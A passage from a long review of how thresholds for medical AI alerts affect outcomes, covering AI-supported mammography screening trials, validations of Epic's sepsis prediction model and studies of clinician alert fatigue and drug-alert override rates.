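AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers with 83 more recalls and cut readings by 44.2%. Of the two increases, only the one in cancers detected was statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded surrounding tissue.

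False positives hardly rose because radiologists rejected many of the software's flags. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the top 1% of risk scores, despite the instruction to recall them. The team also wanted the scores to influence radiologists, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high.

### Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds

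The interval cancer rate shows better than the detection rate whether a programme misses fewer dangerous cancers, because a programme can find more cancers and still miss as many dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93.

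The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The team had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with no change or a small increase.

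Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, which with AI is 338/(338 + 82). It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Screening might have found them in the next round, when some would have been harder to treat, or they might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

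The interval-cancer result is still reassuring about the threshold for adding a second reader. About 92% of women in the AI group had only one radiologist read their mammogram, with no sign of more interval cancers. But single reading may have caused some misses while the software's marks and scores prevented others. Comparing interval cancers among women with low scores in both groups would help separate these effects. That would require running the software on the control group's mammograms, which the team did not do during the trial.

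### Separate settings for "normal" and "look again" in Germany

The German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, used AI to comment on readings, and two radiologists still read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two features of the software, Vara MG, each with its own setting.

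The software tagged the least suspicious 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as "normal" in the worklist. A "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. It showed nothing at first, but if the radiologist judged the mammogram unsuspicious, it displayed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The other 39% or so received neither a tag nor an alert.

A wrong "normal" tag may make a radiologist read too quickly and miss a cancer, while a wrong alert leads to a second look and possibly an unnecessary recall. The threshold for "normal" tags therefore has to allow far fewer errors than the threshold for alerts.

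Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts shown by the safety net. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Those cancers made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have found some of them anyway.

Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds over safety-net mammograms and 30 seconds over those with neither feature. If each alert added about 70 seconds, the alerts took roughly 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes per cancer. This estimate excludes the consensus conferences and the 337 recalls that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, but it is far less than the 100 hours per cancer in MASAI's lowest band.

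The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group. In the control group, where they could not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 mammograms that the software had also classified as normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference is barely larger than chance would readily explain, and the counts are not adjusted for differences between the groups. Still, it is consistent with the reliance on AI that Taib and colleagues found in their experiment, and with the median reading time of only 16 seconds for tagged mammograms.

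PRAIM's comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used it. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4 without. After Eisemann and colleagues weighted the examinations to balance the groups by radiologists and AI predictions, the rates were 37.4 with AI and 38.3 without. The weighting also widened the difference in cancer detection, from 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without to 6.7 and 5.7.

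Both main results of the study therefore depend heavily on the adjustment. Several other adjustment methods gave similar results, and a placebo comparison showed almost no effect where there should have been none. But weighting can't fully replace randomisation, because radiologists may have chosen the AI viewer for unrecorded reasons.

### AI as a third reader in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD avoided this problem by comparing different ways of reading the same 55,581 women's mammograms. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and the software acted as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains the threshold rule. Any mammogram above a preset score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers could then count the cancers that each combination of readers would have found.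 Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, give the results:

| Readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) |

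Replacing one radiologist with AI would halve the initial readings. AuntMinnie reported that it also reduced false positives overall. Using AI as a third reader found the most cancers but saved no initial readings.

These results are more convincing than Elhakim and colleagues' simulation of replacing a reader in Denmark. In Stockholm, doctors could recall and examine women whom only the software had flagged, so the researchers did not have to guess how such disagreements would end. They still had to assume that the consensus conference would make the same decisions with one fewer radiologist.

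### Why recall rose in some programmes and fell in others

The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, September 2026) compared recall with and without AI in six studies. A recall ratio below 1 means that fewer women were recalled with AI.

| Study | Comparison group | Recall ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| US practice using 3D mammograms | Earlier patients | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) |
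| Denmark's Capital Region | Earlier patients | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) |
| PRAIM, Germany | Examinations read without the AI viewer | 0.97 (0.94–1.02) |
| Other 3D mammography study | Other sites in the same period | 1.00 (0.80–1.30) |
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised control group | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Spanish programme | Earlier patients | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) |

The average of 0.95 describes none of these programmes well. Ciurescu and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on where a programme sets the threshold and how it resolves disagreements between radiologists and the software, not on the algorithm.

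The choice of threshold can change the recall rate. In Elhakim and colleagues' simulation, recall rose at one of two nearby thresholds and stayed level at the other. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a UK programme in which the vendor's threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%, which fell to 13.0% after local calibration.

However, the six studies don't show that thresholds caused the differences between them, because they also differed in software, type of mammogram, number of readers and comparison group. Weighting alone changed PRAIM's ratio from 1.16 to 0.97, which is more than half the range of ratios in the table. In the before-and-after studies, recall may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Six studies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

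The AI's role could also matter. In the Spanish programme, two radiologists still read every mammogram, now with AI support, so the software could add suspicions to those the two readers raised themselves. MASAI's low-scoring women had a single reading, which tends to produce fewer false positives and should have limited recall among them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a non-randomised study, apparently the Danish one, in which reading fell by 34% and false positives by 32% while cancer detection rose by 17%.

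A higher recall rate can be acceptable when detection also rises. Hernström and colleagues give figures from a Spanish study that compared 11,998 women with matched women from an earlier period. For ordinary 2D mammograms, recall rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, while detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000. That is fewer than two extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, which most programmes would probably accept.

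MASAI, the only randomised trial in the review by Ciurescu and colleagues, found 29% more cancers, while the five non-randomised studies found 22% more on average. Ciurescu and colleagues distrust the non-randomised gains because confounding could produce them, but MASAI's larger increase means that confounding need not explain the whole gain.

### Why the workload savings can't be averaged

The review lists reductions in reading of 38% to 63%, some measured in use and others simulated. Ciurescu and colleagues did not pool them because the size of the reduction depends on the threshold each programme chooses.

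The reduction in readings in MASAI follows almost entirely from its threshold, which assigned mammograms scoring 10 to two radiologists. These made up 7.2% of mammograms rather than the intended 10%. Reading every mammogram once and 7.2% a second time takes 1.07 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 46%. Consensus meetings and the few unscored mammograms bring the reduction down to 44%. If two radiologists had also read the mammograms scoring 8 and 9, it would have been about 37%.

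The share of mammograms removed can also be larger than the share of reading time saved. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall 15.0% lower. In the AI group, 59% of mammograms would have gone unread, but these took a mean of 39 seconds to read, against 67 for the rest, so leaving them out would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

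### Trials that compare thresholds

MASAI compared two whole reading procedures. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the use of the AI's scores and marks, and the instruction to recall the highest-scoring women. The trial can't show which of these differences led to the extra cancers being found, or whether double reading from a score of 9 would have worked better than from 10. PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD did not randomise women between thresholds either.

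*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that comes closer to testing a threshold. The trial invited women with a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned participants to MRI or no MRI. It can show whether MRI helps women above that threshold, but not whether selecting the top 3% or 15% would have been better.

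None of these trials tested separate thresholds by age or breast density, but PRAIM's results by age give a hint of what they might do. With AI, recall fell by 5.0% among women aged 50 to 59 and rose by 4.1% among those aged 60 to 69. MASAI also found more false positives with AI from the age of 60. In PRAIM, however, the older women had 1.1 more recalls and 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 with AI, so raising their threshold to reduce recalls could lose a very good trade-off between recalls and detection.

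There is less evidence on breast density. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, yet only seven of the 26 studies in the meta-analysis reported performance separately by density. In PRAIM, detection increased by a similar amount in dense breasts (18.7%) and non-dense breasts (16.6%), and Gommers and colleagues found that MASAI's gain in sensitivity was consistent across density groups. Neither result suggests an obvious need for separate thresholds, but the best threshold may still differ between groups even if a single threshold produces similar gains in each.

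The MASAI thresholds may not carry over to newer versions of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A programme that switched to the newer version but kept MASAI's rule would send more of these cancers to two readers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* adds that the trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

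Ciurescu and colleagues found further randomised trials under way in Norway (150,000 women), the United States (400,000) and Czechia (8,000). They also propose a trial across several regions that would use one centrally chosen threshold and treat any local recalibration as a departure from the protocol. That design would show whether results transfer between regions, but not which threshold is best.

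Comparing thresholds by their effect on interval cancers would take a very large trial. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase, and ruling out a 10% increase would take nearly four times as many. A trial could be more efficient if it randomised only the women whose number of readers depends on the threshold. To compare double reading from a score of 8 or from 10, it would randomise women who scored 8 or 9 to one or two readers. In MASAI, 16% of the women screened had these scores.

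## Sepsis alerts in working hospitals

In breast screening, the software scores each woman's mammograms once per round. Epic's sepsis software scores a hospital patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and any of those scores can raise an alert. The threshold therefore affects both which patients staff are alerted to and how often they are alerted to the same patient.

Epic sells electronic patient record software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* put Epic's share at 56% of US hospitals and health systems, so a weakness in its sepsis model can affect many patients.

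### The first Epic model

Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had tested it on a large scale. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, with a PPV of 12%.

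Epic objected that the threshold of 6 was low, although Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that it was within the company's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but could not have raised the sensitivity, which was only a third. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis itself but calls its definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise.

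### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2 followed in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems that had each tuned it. For each system, they found the threshold that 60% of patients with sepsis reached before the sepsis began.

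In the table, a flagged score is any 15-minute score at or above the threshold. It is correct if sepsis begins within the stated time.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
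| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged scores per correct one, 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Flagged scores per correct one, 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Flagged scores per correct one, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 in every system. At the same sensitivity, version 1's PPV was only 7% to 14%.

A shared threshold would perform very differently at different hospitals. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer, because 40% of its patients with sepsis never reached a score of 14. If Emory used a threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of its cases but also send more false alerts.

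One reason is that each health system tunes the model, in effect creating its own version, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing in Cleveland as in Ann Arbor. The patients also differ. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital.

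Hospitals with equal sensitivity can also have different alert workloads. The published figures imply that Michigan would flag about 19% of stays and MetroHealth about 5%. The median Michigan patient received 93 scores and the median MetroHealth patient 11, so a Michigan patient without sepsis had many more chances to cross the threshold.

The 60% sensitivity is a generous estimate. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before their blood count was back. That removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

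### Thresholds by ward and age

Some hospitals already vary the threshold by setting. Aquino describes one that set version 1's threshold at 6 in the emergency department and 8 in inpatient rooms.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group. A locally trained version 2 of the sepsis model scored 198,494 visits and stays, and clinicians did not see the scores. The threshold with the highest Youden index was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Sepsis was more common in the admitted group (10%) than among all patients (2.9%), and the index gives each missed case less weight as prevalence rises. The higher threshold therefore doesn't show that staff should accept fewer false alerts for admitted patients.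 A hospital also could not apply it from arrival, because staff don't yet know which emergency patients they will admit.

Age makes a large difference at a fixed threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) silently ran an untuned version 2 of a sepsis prediction model in three Massachusetts hospitals, with a threshold of 25 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

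| Age group | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

The model flagged nearly a third of the oldest patients without sepsis. The oldest patients as a whole accounted for a quarter of all stays, about 61% of the false alerts and about 57% of the correct ones. Raising their threshold could therefore reduce false alerts but miss many cases. Lowering the threshold for the youngest patients may be more promising, since their alerts had the highest PPV and the model missed nearly two-thirds of their cases. However, 54 cases are too few to determine how far to lower it.

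### Counting stays or predictions

Tuttle and colleagues were mainly interested in how to count alerts. They compared two ways of counting, using the same model, patients and threshold of 25. The PPV was 14.5% per hospital stay, or about six false alerts for each correct one. Per prediction, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

The count by stay used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The count by prediction compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight, and repeated this every hour.

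Suppose one patient is above the threshold at 20 hourly checks in a row and then develops sepsis, while another is above it at 30 checks and never develops sepsis. If each patient's stay counts as one alert, one of the two alerts is correct, so the PPV is 50%. If each check counts as a separate prediction, only the first patient's last eight checks are correct, so the PPV is 8 out of 50, or 16%.

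Counting by stay also makes the model look better at ranking patients, with an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.62 when counting by prediction. Tuttle and colleagues point out that counting by stay leaves out sepsis patients' false alerts from outside the eight-hour window. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, which left less time for false alerts.

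Whether a hospital needs the count by stay or by prediction depends on what staff do after an alert. If they add the patient to a watchlist once, the count by stay is closer to their workload. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the count by prediction is closer, but it can still mislead because one patient can produce many flagged scores. A patient who stays above the threshold for 17 hours produces about 69 flagged scores, and one who is above it for the last four hours before sepsis produces about 16 correct ones. The 24 to 69 flagged scores per correct one in Wong and colleagues' study therefore don't mean that staff would examine 24 to 69 patients to find one with sepsis.

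Version 1 looked bad by both counts. According to Healthcare Innovation, staff who responded to every repeated alert would do 109 evaluations for each case of sepsis within four hours.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Hospitals rarely show staff every flagged score. Many block further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. With an eight-hour block, a patient can trigger at most three alerts a day.

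Wong and colleagues compared the number of flagged scores with the number that would remain as alerts after eight-hour silencing. Without silencing, alerts were most frequent just after admission and then gradually declined. Silencing substantially reduced the total in all four systems, but PPV stayed low. This is unsurprising because silencing removes repeats of both correct and false alerts and does not help distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

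Silencing can also suppress a correct alert. In the Massachusetts data, eight-hour silencing reduced the area under the curve by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then suppresses later alerts. If a nurse dismisses an alert at 8 am and the patient starts to deteriorate at 11 am, the software can't send another alert until 4 pm. A lower threshold could make this worse because the first alert, and the silence after it, would start earlier. The harm may be smaller than calculated, however, since a nurse who has seen one alert may watch that patient more closely.

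In San Diego's emergency departments, the nurse's response to a sepsis alert determined how long further alerts stayed off. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, COMPOSER, which scores patients once an hour. Alerts stayed off for eight hours if the nurse suspected no infection, and for 12 hours if the nurse was about to tell a doctor or treatment was already under way. Patients who had already started the standard set of sepsis treatments triggered no alerts. The study did not compare these rules with turning alerts off for a fixed period.

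### Alerts that come too late

A correct alert may give staff no new information. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where version 1 of the model was in live use at a threshold of 6. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and in 2,253 of those the patient had sepsis at some point. Half of these 2,253 alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero.

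The PPV over the whole visit was 31.4% when the late alerts were counted as correct and about 16% when they were not. For sepsis that began within six hours after the alert, the PPV was 7.6%.

Wong and colleagues compared version 2 with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, which they defined as an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues). The median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. These medians include only patients whose score crossed the threshold before the order, which explains part of the contrast with Houston. A doctor may also suspect sepsis well before ordering anything.

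The alerts were live in all four systems, so they could have inflated their own measured accuracy. The study's definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, and an alert that prompted a doctor to order both for a doubtful case would have made that case more likely to count as sepsis. It is somewhat reassuring that Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after version 2 arrived, but the same hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts.

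Dutta and colleagues' silent trial avoids this problem. The model ranked patients just as well when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may therefore depend partly on signs that staff are already worried, though the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

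Lead time also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found median lead times of 1.4, 3.4 and 4.5 hours under three standard definitions, each with its own rule for when sepsis begins. The PPVs ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%.

The Michigan test of version 1 came closest to counting the alerts that could have changed care. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 were both flagged by the model and late in getting antibiotics. That is one in every 38 flagged stays. The figure rises to one in eight if every flagged patient with sepsis counts as a success.

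### Effects on patients

Few studies have tracked patient outcomes after sepsis alerts. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of its 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured real-world clinical results. The main studies compare alerts with no alerts, or alerts that staff acted on with those they didn't, but none compares two thresholds.

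The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Its alerts used a simple rule instead of a trained model. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert appeared when a patient met at least two of three criteria for breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order.

According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After adjustment for the ward, the period and other factors, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment made such a difference because visible alerts came later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. On wards with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with silent alerts.

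SCREEN also found possible harms. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which often follows antibiotic use, were 30% higher, and the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney support were 20% higher. A lower threshold could add to these harms. The trial tested only one trigger, so it cannot show whether requiring all three criteria would have kept the benefit and avoided some of the harm.

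Two smaller trials measured how quickly patients got antibiotics. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which a sepsis flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. This appears to be a trial that Boussina and colleagues mention as a test of Epic's model. If so, even a model with poor accuracy may help when someone is ready to act on its alerts, although the pharmacist's involvement could account for much of the gain. In the other trial, in Thailand, alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

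Observational studies report larger effects, but their results are harder to trust. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. For the TREWS system, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Clinicians may act fastest on the clearest cases, so the alert may not explain the difference. Dutta and colleagues warn of another bias in a before-and-after study of Epic's model that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among sepsis patients falls even if the alerts save no lives.

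At two San Diego hospitals, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in the five months after COMPOSER went live, 1.9 percentage points fewer than a statistical model predicted. The rate had been 10.3% before, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. The fall was significant at one hospital but not at the other. Boussina and colleagues did not study the effects on flagged patients who did not have sepsis.

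The team had set COMPOSER's threshold at 80% sensitivity, where earlier work had found a PPV of about 20%. The alerts went to nurses, who received an average of 1.65 each per month and said they would notify a doctor immediately in about 55% of cases. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest testing different thresholds for nurses and physicians. Having nurses screen the alerts, as San Diego did, may have a similar effect with a single threshold if the alerts they pass on are correct more often than the ones they dismiss. The study doesn't report how many of each were correct.

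## Alert fatigue in override logs, reading times and surveys

Hospitals have logged responses to drug alerts for much longer than responses to AI alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's allergies, their other drugs and the usual dose limits, and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than a model's score, but the logs cover millions of alerts and show how clinicians respond when they get many alerts that are mostly unhelpful.

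### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue could arise from overload or desensitisation. Overloaded clinicians get so many alerts, and so many useless ones, that they can no longer pick out those that matter. Desensitised clinicians respond less each time they see the same alert, even if they get few alerts in total. A higher threshold would help with overload because it removes alerts, but retiring old alerts or changing how they look might work better against desensitisation.

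Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

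The researchers tested for overload by comparing clinicians. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so a busy practice alone did not seem to reduce acceptance.

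If the first of these associations is causal, adding a reminder could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 60 per 100 visits. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall by 30%, to 14%, and the clinician would accept 56 per 100 visits. But the 95% confidence interval for this relative drop runs from 18% to 40%, and with an 18% drop the clinician would accept about 66.

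The association may not be causal, because clinicians who get more reminders also differ in other ways. Overload cannot explain why clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as how many drugs patients take. A similar factor could have contributed to the 30% figure.

One test for desensitisation tracked 46 clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders. If the clinicians had become desensitised, acceptance should have started high and then declined, but this happened for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. Even that decline probably had another cause, since more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

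Six reminders are a weak test of desensitisation. The health centres had used the same record system since 2003, so clinicians may have stopped paying attention to its alerts long before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also treated repeated alerts as a sign of overload, although desensitisation would lower the response to them too. They cite another study in which doctors' response to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

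Clinicians may also have good reasons to ignore a repeat. Those who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it overrode 51.9%. A doctor may dismiss a repeated vaccine reminder because the patient has already refused the vaccine, rather than because of alert fatigue.

### What an override rate measures

Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review reprinted in a Dutch thesis by van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The review covered 17 papers, of which nine gave figures for drug alerts, all published between 2000 and 2004.

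The 49% override rate at the low end of the range is the lowest in a five-year series on alerts for definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the highest was 73%. The 96% at the high end is for alerts about medium-severity drug interactions in Boston primary care, so neither figure is an average for a whole hospital. The range also leaves out some lower rates, such as 27% for serious overdose warnings at one hospital and 35% for drug interactions in Montreal primary care.

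More recent override rates are often near the top of the range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports an override rate of 95% across 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders there produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

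A high override rate does not by itself mean that clinicians are making mistakes. Let v be the PPV, d the share of false alerts that clinicians override, and w the share of correct alerts that they override. Then:

Override rate = (1 − v) × d + v × w

Only w measures error in overriding. In the invented batch of 1,000 head CTs, 98 of the 117 alerts at the lower threshold are false. A radiologist who dismisses all 98 and accepts the 19 that correctly flag a bleed has an override rate of 84%. Another who dismisses 84% of alerts at random has the same rate but misses about 16 of those 19 correct alerts. At the higher threshold, the first radiologist is no more careful, but their override rate falls to 63% because a smaller share of the alerts is false.

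Someone has to review the cases to tell which overrides were right. In one study included in van der Sijs's review, the assessors agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. An alert can be valid without requiring a different drug, for instance when the doctor already plans to monitor the patient. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

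Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. But the researchers had picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the share of inappropriate overrides among all clinicians may have been lower.

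Few overrides lead to harm that a doctor could have prevented. In three studies in the 2006 review, an adverse event followed between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Two of these studies also judged whether the harm was preventable. Preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. A rate of 0.8% means eight patients harmed per 1,000 overrides, which is not negligible in a hospital that logs thousands. Accepting an alert can also cause harm if the doctor cancels a drug that the patient needs.

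### Sorting alerts by severity

A hospital can treat alert types differently without removing any of them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals, only one of which sorted its drug interaction alerts into tiers by severity. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

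An acceptance rate of 100% suggests that the software did not let clinicians override these alerts. If so, the comparison shows that a compulsory alert changes prescribing, but not that tiers make clinicians pay more attention. Each group had only one hospital, so other differences between the hospitals could also have contributed to the result.

This is still some of the most direct field evidence on treating case types differently. It concerns how an alert appears and what the clinician must do about it, whereas a threshold determines whether an alert appears at all. A radiology department could do something similar by interrupting radiologists for a suspected large bleed and only marking a suspected old one on the worklist, with the same threshold for both.

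Clinicians don't consistently respond more to severe alerts. The table gives override rates from two of the studies that van der Sijs reviewed.

| Alert | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, teaching hospital | 27% | – | 53% |
| Contraindication, teaching hospital | 73% | – | 85% |
| Drug interaction, teaching hospital | 85% | – | 93% |
| Drug interaction, primary care | 89% | 96% | 85% |

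At the teaching hospital, override rates depended more on the kind of alert than on its severity. Doctors overrode serious drug-interaction alerts more often than minor overdose alerts, perhaps because the remedy for an overdose is obvious. In primary care, doctors overrode alerts for the least severe interactions least often.

Telling doctors how serious an alert is can also increase overriding. When Van der Sijs added seriousness levels to the text of drug alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if the extra overrides were of minor alerts.

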